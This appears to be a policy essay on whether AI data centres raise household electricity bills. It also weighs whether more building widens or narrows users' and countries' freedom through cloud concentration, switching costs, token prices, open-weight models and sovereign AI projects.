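Data centres could raise household electricity bills even in Texas, which has no capacity auction, and this suggests that ITIF is not entirely right. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of opening all 371 data centre projects announced in the state, totalling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. It first works out the cheapest mix of new plants and lines that would serve the projects, then the effect on wholesale prices and transmission charges. In the model, using 2023 weather, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With the weather of other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

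About two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices and a third from transmission charges. Wholesale prices rise because the extra demand brings more expensive generation into use, and everyone pays the higher price. If regulators left data centres out when dividing up the cost of the new lines, the increase would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. So a rule that makes developers pay for their lines helps, but it doesn't address the rise in wholesale prices, which accounts for most of the increase.

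Developers will probably not build everything they have announced, but even a quarter of the demand produced 60% of the wholesale effect in the model. The model covers only May to October, assumes perfect foresight and uses an artificial copy of the transmission network, so its results are better for comparing policies than for predicting bills.

### When new demand lowers bills

New customers can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents each. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents. At $200 million, the average stays at 10 cents. Georgia Power's Aaron Mitchell told state legislators that 3,300 megawatts of new generation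 for data centres would reduce other customers' bills, according to WWNO's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* (2025). That is possible if the data centres pay enough and remain customers.

There is some evidence that data centres have lowered household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10% increase in data centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could be misleading, because developers prefer places with cheap power. To try to avoid this problem, the paper uses a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres tend to follow the cables, but the planners did not choose routes with today's electricity prices in mind. The paper compares states in the same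 region that were given more or less highway in the plan, allowing for population and economic output.

They calculate that data centres cut the average household's electricity price by 6% between 2019 and 2024. But their estimate for those years alone would make the cut roughly 3%, and they found almost no effect when they compared each state with itself over time. Since the highway plan never changes, their main method can't rule out that other lasting differences between neighbouring states explain the result. Watten works for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. Still, the results are good evidence that data centres didn't cause a large national price rise before 2025.

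Other researchers have found small increases. Market Business News' *Data centors had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describes a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on 385 data centres and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. The economists estimated what prices would have been without the new data centres and concluded that the centres had raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase, and industrial prices by $5.40. The effect on households was smaller where the utility already had experience with large industrial customers. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on monthly household bills at first, but less certain signs of increases four or five years after a data centre opened. That delay is plausible because utilities recover costs gradually.

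The industry has emphasised the more favourable research. The Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026) announced a review the trade group commissioned from the consulting firm E3. E3 attributes higher bills to inflation, ageing grids, gas prices and wildfires, among other causes. A Columbia University review supported by Google's charitable arm reaches a similar conclusion, according to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*. Both reviews are probably right about the past national average. But even E3 attributes about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centres, which is close to the monitor's figure.

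The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Data centres could lower bills when utilities had spare capacity and could build cheaply. Watten and his co-authors warn that the effect could reverse if supply is short or utilities build for demand that never arrives. PJM's price rise reached customers in June 2025, after the period their data cover, and gas turbines can now take as long as seven years to arrive. A result from 2019 is a poor guide to what happens when many data centres need power at the same time.

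### Who pays for the lines

Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of infrastructure spending on four major grids in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that data centre operators paid 38% of that and other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. This is largely because a formula splits the cost of new infrastructure among customers according to their past consumption. A data centre that hasn't opened has no past consumption, so existing customers pay for the lines it needs.

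Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion but were billed more than $16 billion. They overpaid by more than $12 billion, over twice what data centre operators underpaid, so other businesses apparently underpaid too. Fixing the terms for data centres alone would correct less than half of the overpayment.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, reviewed utilities' filings in seven PJM states and found that the utilities had passed on at least $4.3 billion in data centre connection costs to customers in 2024. Not all of this is a subsidy, because data centre companies also pay transmission charges once their centres open, but nothing guarantees that they will keep paying for as long as the lines last.

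The Cornell researchers also found that some states with the largest price increases, such as West Virginia and Ohio, were among those that use generative AI least. If data centres benefit the whole country by keeping it ahead of China, as supporters of building first might argue, then federal taxpayers have a reason to share the cost. That benefit doesn't explain why households in West Virginia should pay more than those in New England, where few companies have built data centres.

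### What is binding

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is the Trump administration's main answer to these complaints. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centres and to pay for the power lines and other equipment the centres need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity, according to TechInformed. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* reports that 23 governors and 187 utilities and developers had also signed by July.

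The terms are good, and having the companies pay for unused power is just what the households in the example need. But the pledge is voluntary, and Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* notes that putting it into practice will be up to utilities and regulators. A company that builds its own power station may still need the grid when the station fails.

Congress had not done much more by early October. The House had passed the Ratepayer Protection Act with support from both parties, but the bill would only require states to consider making large users pay the costs they cause. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, opposed it because its protections were voluntary, and he backed a stricter bill, the GRID Savings Act.

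Special tariffs for large users are binding once a state commission approves them. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. Discouraging speculative requests is probably the tariff's greatest benefit, because a utility with a realistic forecast is less likely to build too much.

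Virginia's regulators approved a similar tariff for Dominion Energy, starting in 2027. New customers that need 25 megawatts or more must commit for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity and 60% of the generation capacity they reserve. For the $1 billion plant in the example, 60% of the cost over 14 years is $210 million. A customer that uses all the power it reserves would pay more, but even the full cost for 14 years, $350 million, would leave $650 million for others to pay.

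Many tariffs also charge too little. The Independent's *As electric bills rise, evidence mounts that data centers share blame* reports that in 2025 the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie examined 20 special rates for data centres in 16 states and found that they fell well short of covering the cost of a new gas plant. Even a tariff that covered this cost would not reverse the rise in market prices for other customers in PJM or Texas.

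### Old coal, new gas and private power

In April 2025 President Trump cited the growth of AI data centres in an order meant to keep power stations running. The next month the Energy Department told the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep it open, eight days before it was due to close. By the end of September this had cost a net $80 million, which federal regulators allowed the owner to recover from customers across much of the Midwest. Supporters can reasonably argue that an old plant is the quickest source of power in a shortage. It also commits customers to paying for a shorter time than a new plant would, because its owner can close it when the shortage ends.

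Coal plants in PJM generated 19% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). Demand from AI can explain only part of the increase, because overall demand rose by just 3.7%. Fuel costs accounted for more than half of the rise in PJM's energy prices, and expensive gas makes coal more attractive.

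New gas plants are a longer commitment. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators allowed Entergy to build three, for roughly $3 billion, mainly to supply a Meta data centre. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, while such plants usually run for 30 or more. Meta may well renew it, but Entergy's other customers bear much of the risk that it won't. They could be left helping to pay for underused plants, which is the "gas lock-in" that Amory Lovins and Justin Locke warned about.

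Some developers prefer to generate their own power, as proposed for the Stratos Project in Utah. If a data centre has no connection to the grid, its owner and lenders bear the loss when demand falls short. But its neighbours still live with the pollution, and the data centre contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs. Private plants also compete with utilities for gas and turbines. Watten and his co-authors estimate that data centres accounted for only about 2% of American gas consumption in 2024, too little to move prices much, but that share is growing.

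A data centre can also have a power plant beside it and stay connected to the grid. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants at all the Texas sites, the price increase for households fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Households seem to do best when new power stations open at the same time as the data centres they supply and the companies guarantee payment for the life of the equipment. Such guarantees are much rarer than simultaneous openings.

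### The data that would show a subsidy

Economists usually say a customer is subsidised if it pays less than the extra cost of serving it. If a data centre adds $100 million a year to a utility's costs and pays $110 million, other customers gain $10 million, even if the data centre pays a lower rate than they do. If it pays $90 million, they lose $10 million. To apply this test, regulators would need to know each large customer's added costs and payments over the whole life of the plants and lines. They would also need to count the effect on market prices, which doesn't appear in any one utility's accounts.

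Much of this information is confidential or hard to find in filings, and households rarely see it on a bill. Developments Today's *Hidden Costs of the AI Boom* reports an estimate that data centres add at least $10.60 a month to the average bill from Entergy Mississippi, which doesn't list the charge separately. Commissions could publish the length of each contract, the minimum payment, the exit fee and who guarantees it, without revealing trade secrets about chips or models. Alongside these, they could publish the amount still owed on the plant when the contract ends, which is $750 million in the example.

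Utilities could also report each year how much power data centres had requested, reserved under contract and used. A wide gap between the power requested and the power used would show that customers were paying for demand that had been forecast but had not appeared. To measure the effect on bills, researchers would need to compare similar households served by utilities with and without new data centres. They should follow these households for at least five years, since the Rutgers researchers saw signs of an increase only after four or five.

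## Whether more building frees users and countries or ties them to a few platforms

Most households can't choose their electricity utility, but people who use AI can still choose a supplier. Those who want to build first expect new data centres to give them more choice. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf expect the same data centres to concentrate power in a few companies. Both sides may be right, because they have different freedoms in mind:

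- **Use:** people can get capable AI at a price they can afford.
- **Exit:** they can change supplier without losing much.
- **Refusal:** they can do without AI and still work, study and deal with the state.
- **Voice:** they have some say in the rules that govern it.

Building can widen the first of these and narrow the rest. Suppose new data centres make AI so cheap that a clinic uses an assistant to write up every consultation. The clinic saves money and stops training staff to take notes, so it can no longer easily refuse AI. Its records and software fit one supplier's system, so leaving becomes expensive. When the supplier changes its terms, the clinic accepts them. Nobody forced the clinic to do this, and it may still be better off than before, which is roughly the bargain Lewis Mumford described.

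More building can give both users and countries more freedom. If several companies own the new data centres, leaving any one platform gets easier. A data centre on a country's own soil also gives its courts something to enforce a ruling against.

The ability to refuse AI gets the least attention, perhaps because few people want to refuse something useful. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it had added Copilot, its AI assistant, to household subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to think they must pay more or cancel, when a cheaper plan without Copilot existed. Customers found that plan only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

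### How concentrated the cloud is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) recorded a slow rise in their combined share from 61% to 63% over the two years to the third quarter of 2025. They lost about as much in the following year, though their sales grew quickly throughout.

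The building boom has let in other companies, including "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which specialise in renting out AI chips. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. This is good evidence for the view that more supply will weaken the big platforms. But Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, thinks many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and expects consolidation.

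Market shares can also hide who depends on whom. Microsoft provided more than 60% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Anthropic runs its models largely on machines at Amazon and Google. If a customer leaves Amazon's cloud to buy directly from Anthropic, some of the money may still go to Amazon.

The most thorough official study is the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. In the market for basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area, it put Google's share at 5–10% and those of Amazon and Microsoft at 30–40% each. Amazon and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration rather than an estimate, the CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million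 a year if the two companies' prices were 5% too high.

In the CMA's view, large investments in new construction can benefit customers but can also deter rivals, who must spend heavily on buildings and servers before they can compete. Larger providers also have lower average costs. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed competition much, partly because so few customers, mostly AI developers, were renting AI chips. That finding is dated, as Synergy now attributes about a third of the market to AI services.

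### What it costs to leave

Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider each year. Some may stay because they are satisfied, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found several obstacles to switching or using more than one provider. Providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer that switches has to rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Splitting work between two clouds causes delays when data travels between them.

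Suppose a firm spends £100,000 a year on its cloud and a rival offers the same service for £90,000. Moving would cost £5,000 in egress fees and £45,000 to rewrite software and train staff. The firm would need five years to recover the £50,000. If regulators abolished the fees, it would still need four and a half years.

Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, cloud customers need to give at most two months' notice to leave a provider, which then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The act also requires them to make their systems work together better, which could matter more in the long run but is much harder to enforce.

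Britain has relied on negotiation. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) set out its programme in March, after Amazon and Microsoft had offered concessions. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* notes that the concessions included extending the EU's standards to British customers. The CMA reported that by October the two companies had abolished transfer fees for customers who change provider and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. They were also introducing AI tools that automate parts of the move. AI might therefore make it easier to leave a cloud provider, because it is good at rewriting software.

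The remaining obstacles are more technical. In November the CMA asked developers for evidence about two of them, according to its page *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One is identity and access management, which controls which files employees and programs can open. The other is Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines and should in principle let those programs move between clouds.

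Software licences can also tie customers to a platform. In its 2025 decision the CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. The CMA now proposes to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company. It wants to find out whether other AI suppliers can compete fairly with Copilot inside the programs that around 20 million Britons use each month.

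### When the developers are customers

AI developers depend on the cloud companies as well. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, the developers promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds, so some of the money came back as sales. Some contracts restricted the developers' dealings with other cloud companies. Switching to another company's AI chips could also take a long time, because software written for one kind of chip may not run on another.

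The three investors, which also make competing models, learned a great deal about their partners' models, customers and revenue. One called this information a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. An employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. When compute is short, a small developer may be free to choose any cloud but find that none has capacity.

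Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican FTC commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that section because a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions. He also made the race argument, warning that rushing to regulate could move AI to hostile foreign states. Yet he wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers. He thought those developers might be the greatest challenge so far to the large companies' dominance.

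Events have partly supported him. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft. Neither is now tied to its original backers, but both signed with another of the same three cloud companies. A start-up without billions to spend could not have bargained as they did.

### Falling prices

Switching AI models is much easier than switching cloud providers. A program that sends text to one company's model can often send it to another's after a few changes, so the companies compete on price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. The other two of the three largest AI labs also cut prices within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar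 AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price American firms actually paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September, based on data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending.

How fast AI prices fall depends on what is measured. Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which falls 47% every quarter, or by a factor of 13 in a year, according to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 75% of a set of doctoral-level science questions, at about 30 cents per question. Eighteen months later, Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

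*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead tracks the prices of whole classes of model, each of which improves over time. The price of the cheapest class halves every 1.1 years, a fall of about 47% a year. Flagship prices show no clear decline, mainly because models that reason at length before answering cost about 31 times as much as those that don't. So almost everyone can soon afford the AI of a year or two ago, while the best remains expensive. That suits the clinic, but it is less help to a hospital's security team if the attackers are paying for the best models.

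Data centres may not have caused the fall in token prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026. If a surplus of compute had made tokens cheap, rents should have fallen too. Phillips attributes the lower token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. More data centres could still lower rents, provided there are chips to fill them.

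The gap between the two prices is a reason for caution. Phillips thinks AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. If investors lose patience, some companies will close and the survivors may raise their prices. The effect on a firm that has reorganised its work around 20-cent tokens will then depend on how easily it can leave. So far, the heaviest users seem to be the least locked in. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that they are slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can do much of the work.

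### Open-weight models as a way out

Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. Users can also retrain it, which gives them some say in its rules. After DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

The best open-weight models are now good enough for most office work, but they trail the best closed ones by several months. That delay hardly matters for writing letters or summarising records. It matters more for difficult software work, where a model may need the extra ability to finish the job.

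Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most people. A model's parameters have to fit in a computer's fast memory. Kimi K2, an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, and processing text requires more memory on top of that. A good graphics card for a gaming computer holds 24 to 32 gigabytes. Running the model properly takes something like a server with eight data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a hospital group or a city could afford but a household couldn't.

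A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes and fits on the gaming card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models able to run on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That comparison is based on test scores, and small models probably fall further behind in long or unusual tasks.

Many users of open-weight models rent a machine, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so they still depend on a cloud company even though they no longer depend on the model's developer. They can move the same model to another host, and new data centres under independent owners would give them more hosts to choose from. Right-to-compute laws protect a person's own server but don't make it cheaper.

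The other weakness is supply. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American or European who relies on them still depends on a foreign supplier. This is less risky than it sounds, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides. But a model gradually becomes obsolete if nobody updates it, and a company can keep its next one closed, as Alibaba has done with some of its most capable models. Licences can also exclude some users. Meta withheld the rights to its Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU.

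The owner of an open-weight model can test it as much as they like. But few developers publish their training data, and nobody can find a hidden fault by reading through billions of parameters.

### How sovereign AI became a product and a policy

In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a country's data contain its language, history and culture, so the country should not leave others to refine the data and sell back the result. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion in revenue from such "sovereign AI" that financial year, over twice as much as the year before.

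A government such as France's or India's has little hope of overtaking the United States in AI and may not want to, but it fears having no infrastructure of its own when others set the terms for using AI. This fear differs from the fear of losing a race, but it leads to the same practical conclusion, that the country should build data centres soon.

European leaders adopted the goal for their own reasons. In February 2025, at the Paris summit where J.D. Vance praised building, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By the end of that year, the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", publicly supported centres where researchers and start-ups can use supercomputers and get help with them.

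Three incidents in 2025 show what worried them:

- The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.
- A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.
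- Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and restored them days later after Nayara went to court. The sanctions in that case were European.

Countries that want protection from Washington's decisions can therefore be the source of the same risk for others.

Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as "not becoming an economic hostage". The essay argues that the arms race metaphor harms every country except the United States and China, because it reduces their strategy to picking a side. About two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods is in components, so no country can make everything AI requires. The essay recommends that governments instead find where they have only one supplier, support open models, and use public purchasing and competition law to create alternatives. Vietnam, for example,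 combines a national technology company and research on local language models with foreign partnerships.

The essay accuses Britain of undermining itself by choosing AI as a growth industry for British companies while signalling that it will pull back from enforcing competition law against dominant companies. The CMA's decision to negotiate over cloud services is consistent with that criticism, though the end of transfer fees is a reasonable counterargument.

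Public spending can deepen dependence too. In a 2024 collection of essays, the AI Now Institute pointed out that national projects often end up tied to the same companies. Mistral, which France hoped would become a national champion, sold a minority stake to Microsoft. One contributor wrote that Britain's public supercomputer "offers a fantasy of independence". India's public computing centre, AIRAWAT, avoided commercial clouds, but its capacity was tiny compared with theirs.

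That criticism equates chips with services too readily. Chips, like solar panels, keep working after the seller stops selling them, while a provider can cut off a rented service the same day. A government that buys Nvidia's chips still depends on Nvidia for its *next* supercomputer, but it has time to look for another supplier.

### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a local technology group whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, agreed to build the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it using Nvidia's chips. In November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

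Four months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a language model they had trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, using Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

| | Stargate UAE | Apertus |
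|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | G42 has the site. OpenAI keeps its models. | Swiss public institutions made it. Anyone may keep and change a copy. |
| Who can cut it off? | Washington, by refusing chip licences, and the American operators. | Nobody can withdraw existing copies. Bern could stop funding the next version, and Washington could restrict chips for it. |
| Who can inspect it? | American officials can check how G42 uses the chips. Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's models. | Anyone can examine the parameters, the code and the method of assembling the training data. |

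The Emirates get much more of the first freedom, since they can use some of the world's best models at great scale. They also have some leverage, because American companies want their money and energy. Switzerland gets more exit and voice, but from a model that was well behind the best closed ones when it was released. Its independence is also incomplete. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule left Switzerland off the list of close allies with unrestricted access to advanced chips. President Trump dropped the rule that May, before it took effect, but another president could write a new one.

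Public projects are unlikely to reach the frontier with budgets close to their present ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. JUPITER, the German supercomputer at the centre of one of the EU's AI factories, cost about €500 million, which Anthropic now spends in less than a week.

A weaker domestic model can still be worth having because it gives a government an alternative to a foreign supplier. Suppose a foreign service is worth $100 million a year to a government, and a domestic substitute would be worth $70 million after its running costs. The supplier could charge nearly $100 million if there were no substitute, but with one available, the government would switch once the price passed $30 million. The substitute can therefore save a lot of money even if nobody uses it much, provided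 that officials keep it running and the supplier believes they would switch. This potential saving is a better argument for projects like Apertus than the hope of catching up.

### Signs of more or less dependence

The ban on switching charges in January 2027 will be an early test of whether fees keep customers from changing cloud provider. If the share of European customers who switch is still below 1% a year later, fees were never the main obstacle, and regulators should concentrate on making software portable. If it rises to several per cent, the three largest companies' market share will matter less than it does now, because customers can leave a provider that treats them badly. Researchers who track that market share should also record who owns the machines that neoclouds and AI developers use.

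AI companies can hardly sell tokens below cost forever, and how customers respond to higher prices will show how free they are to leave. If one company raises its prices and its customers quickly switch to another, the market is working, but if they complain and keep paying, their dependence has grown while AI was cheap. Leaving would be easier if the gap between open-weight and closed models shrank, especially if companies in several countries kept releasing open-weight models and ordinary institutions could afford to run them.

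A government could best test its independence from foreign suppliers with a yearly drill. Officials would disconnect a supplier from a hospital booking system or a tax office for a day and see what still works. The number of essential services that keep running is a better measure of sovereignty than the number of chips in the country.

People's ability to refuse AI needs its own measure. Regulators could check whether people can still buy ordinary software without an AI assistant, and whether those who don't use AI can apply for a benefit or see a doctor without paying more or waiting longer.
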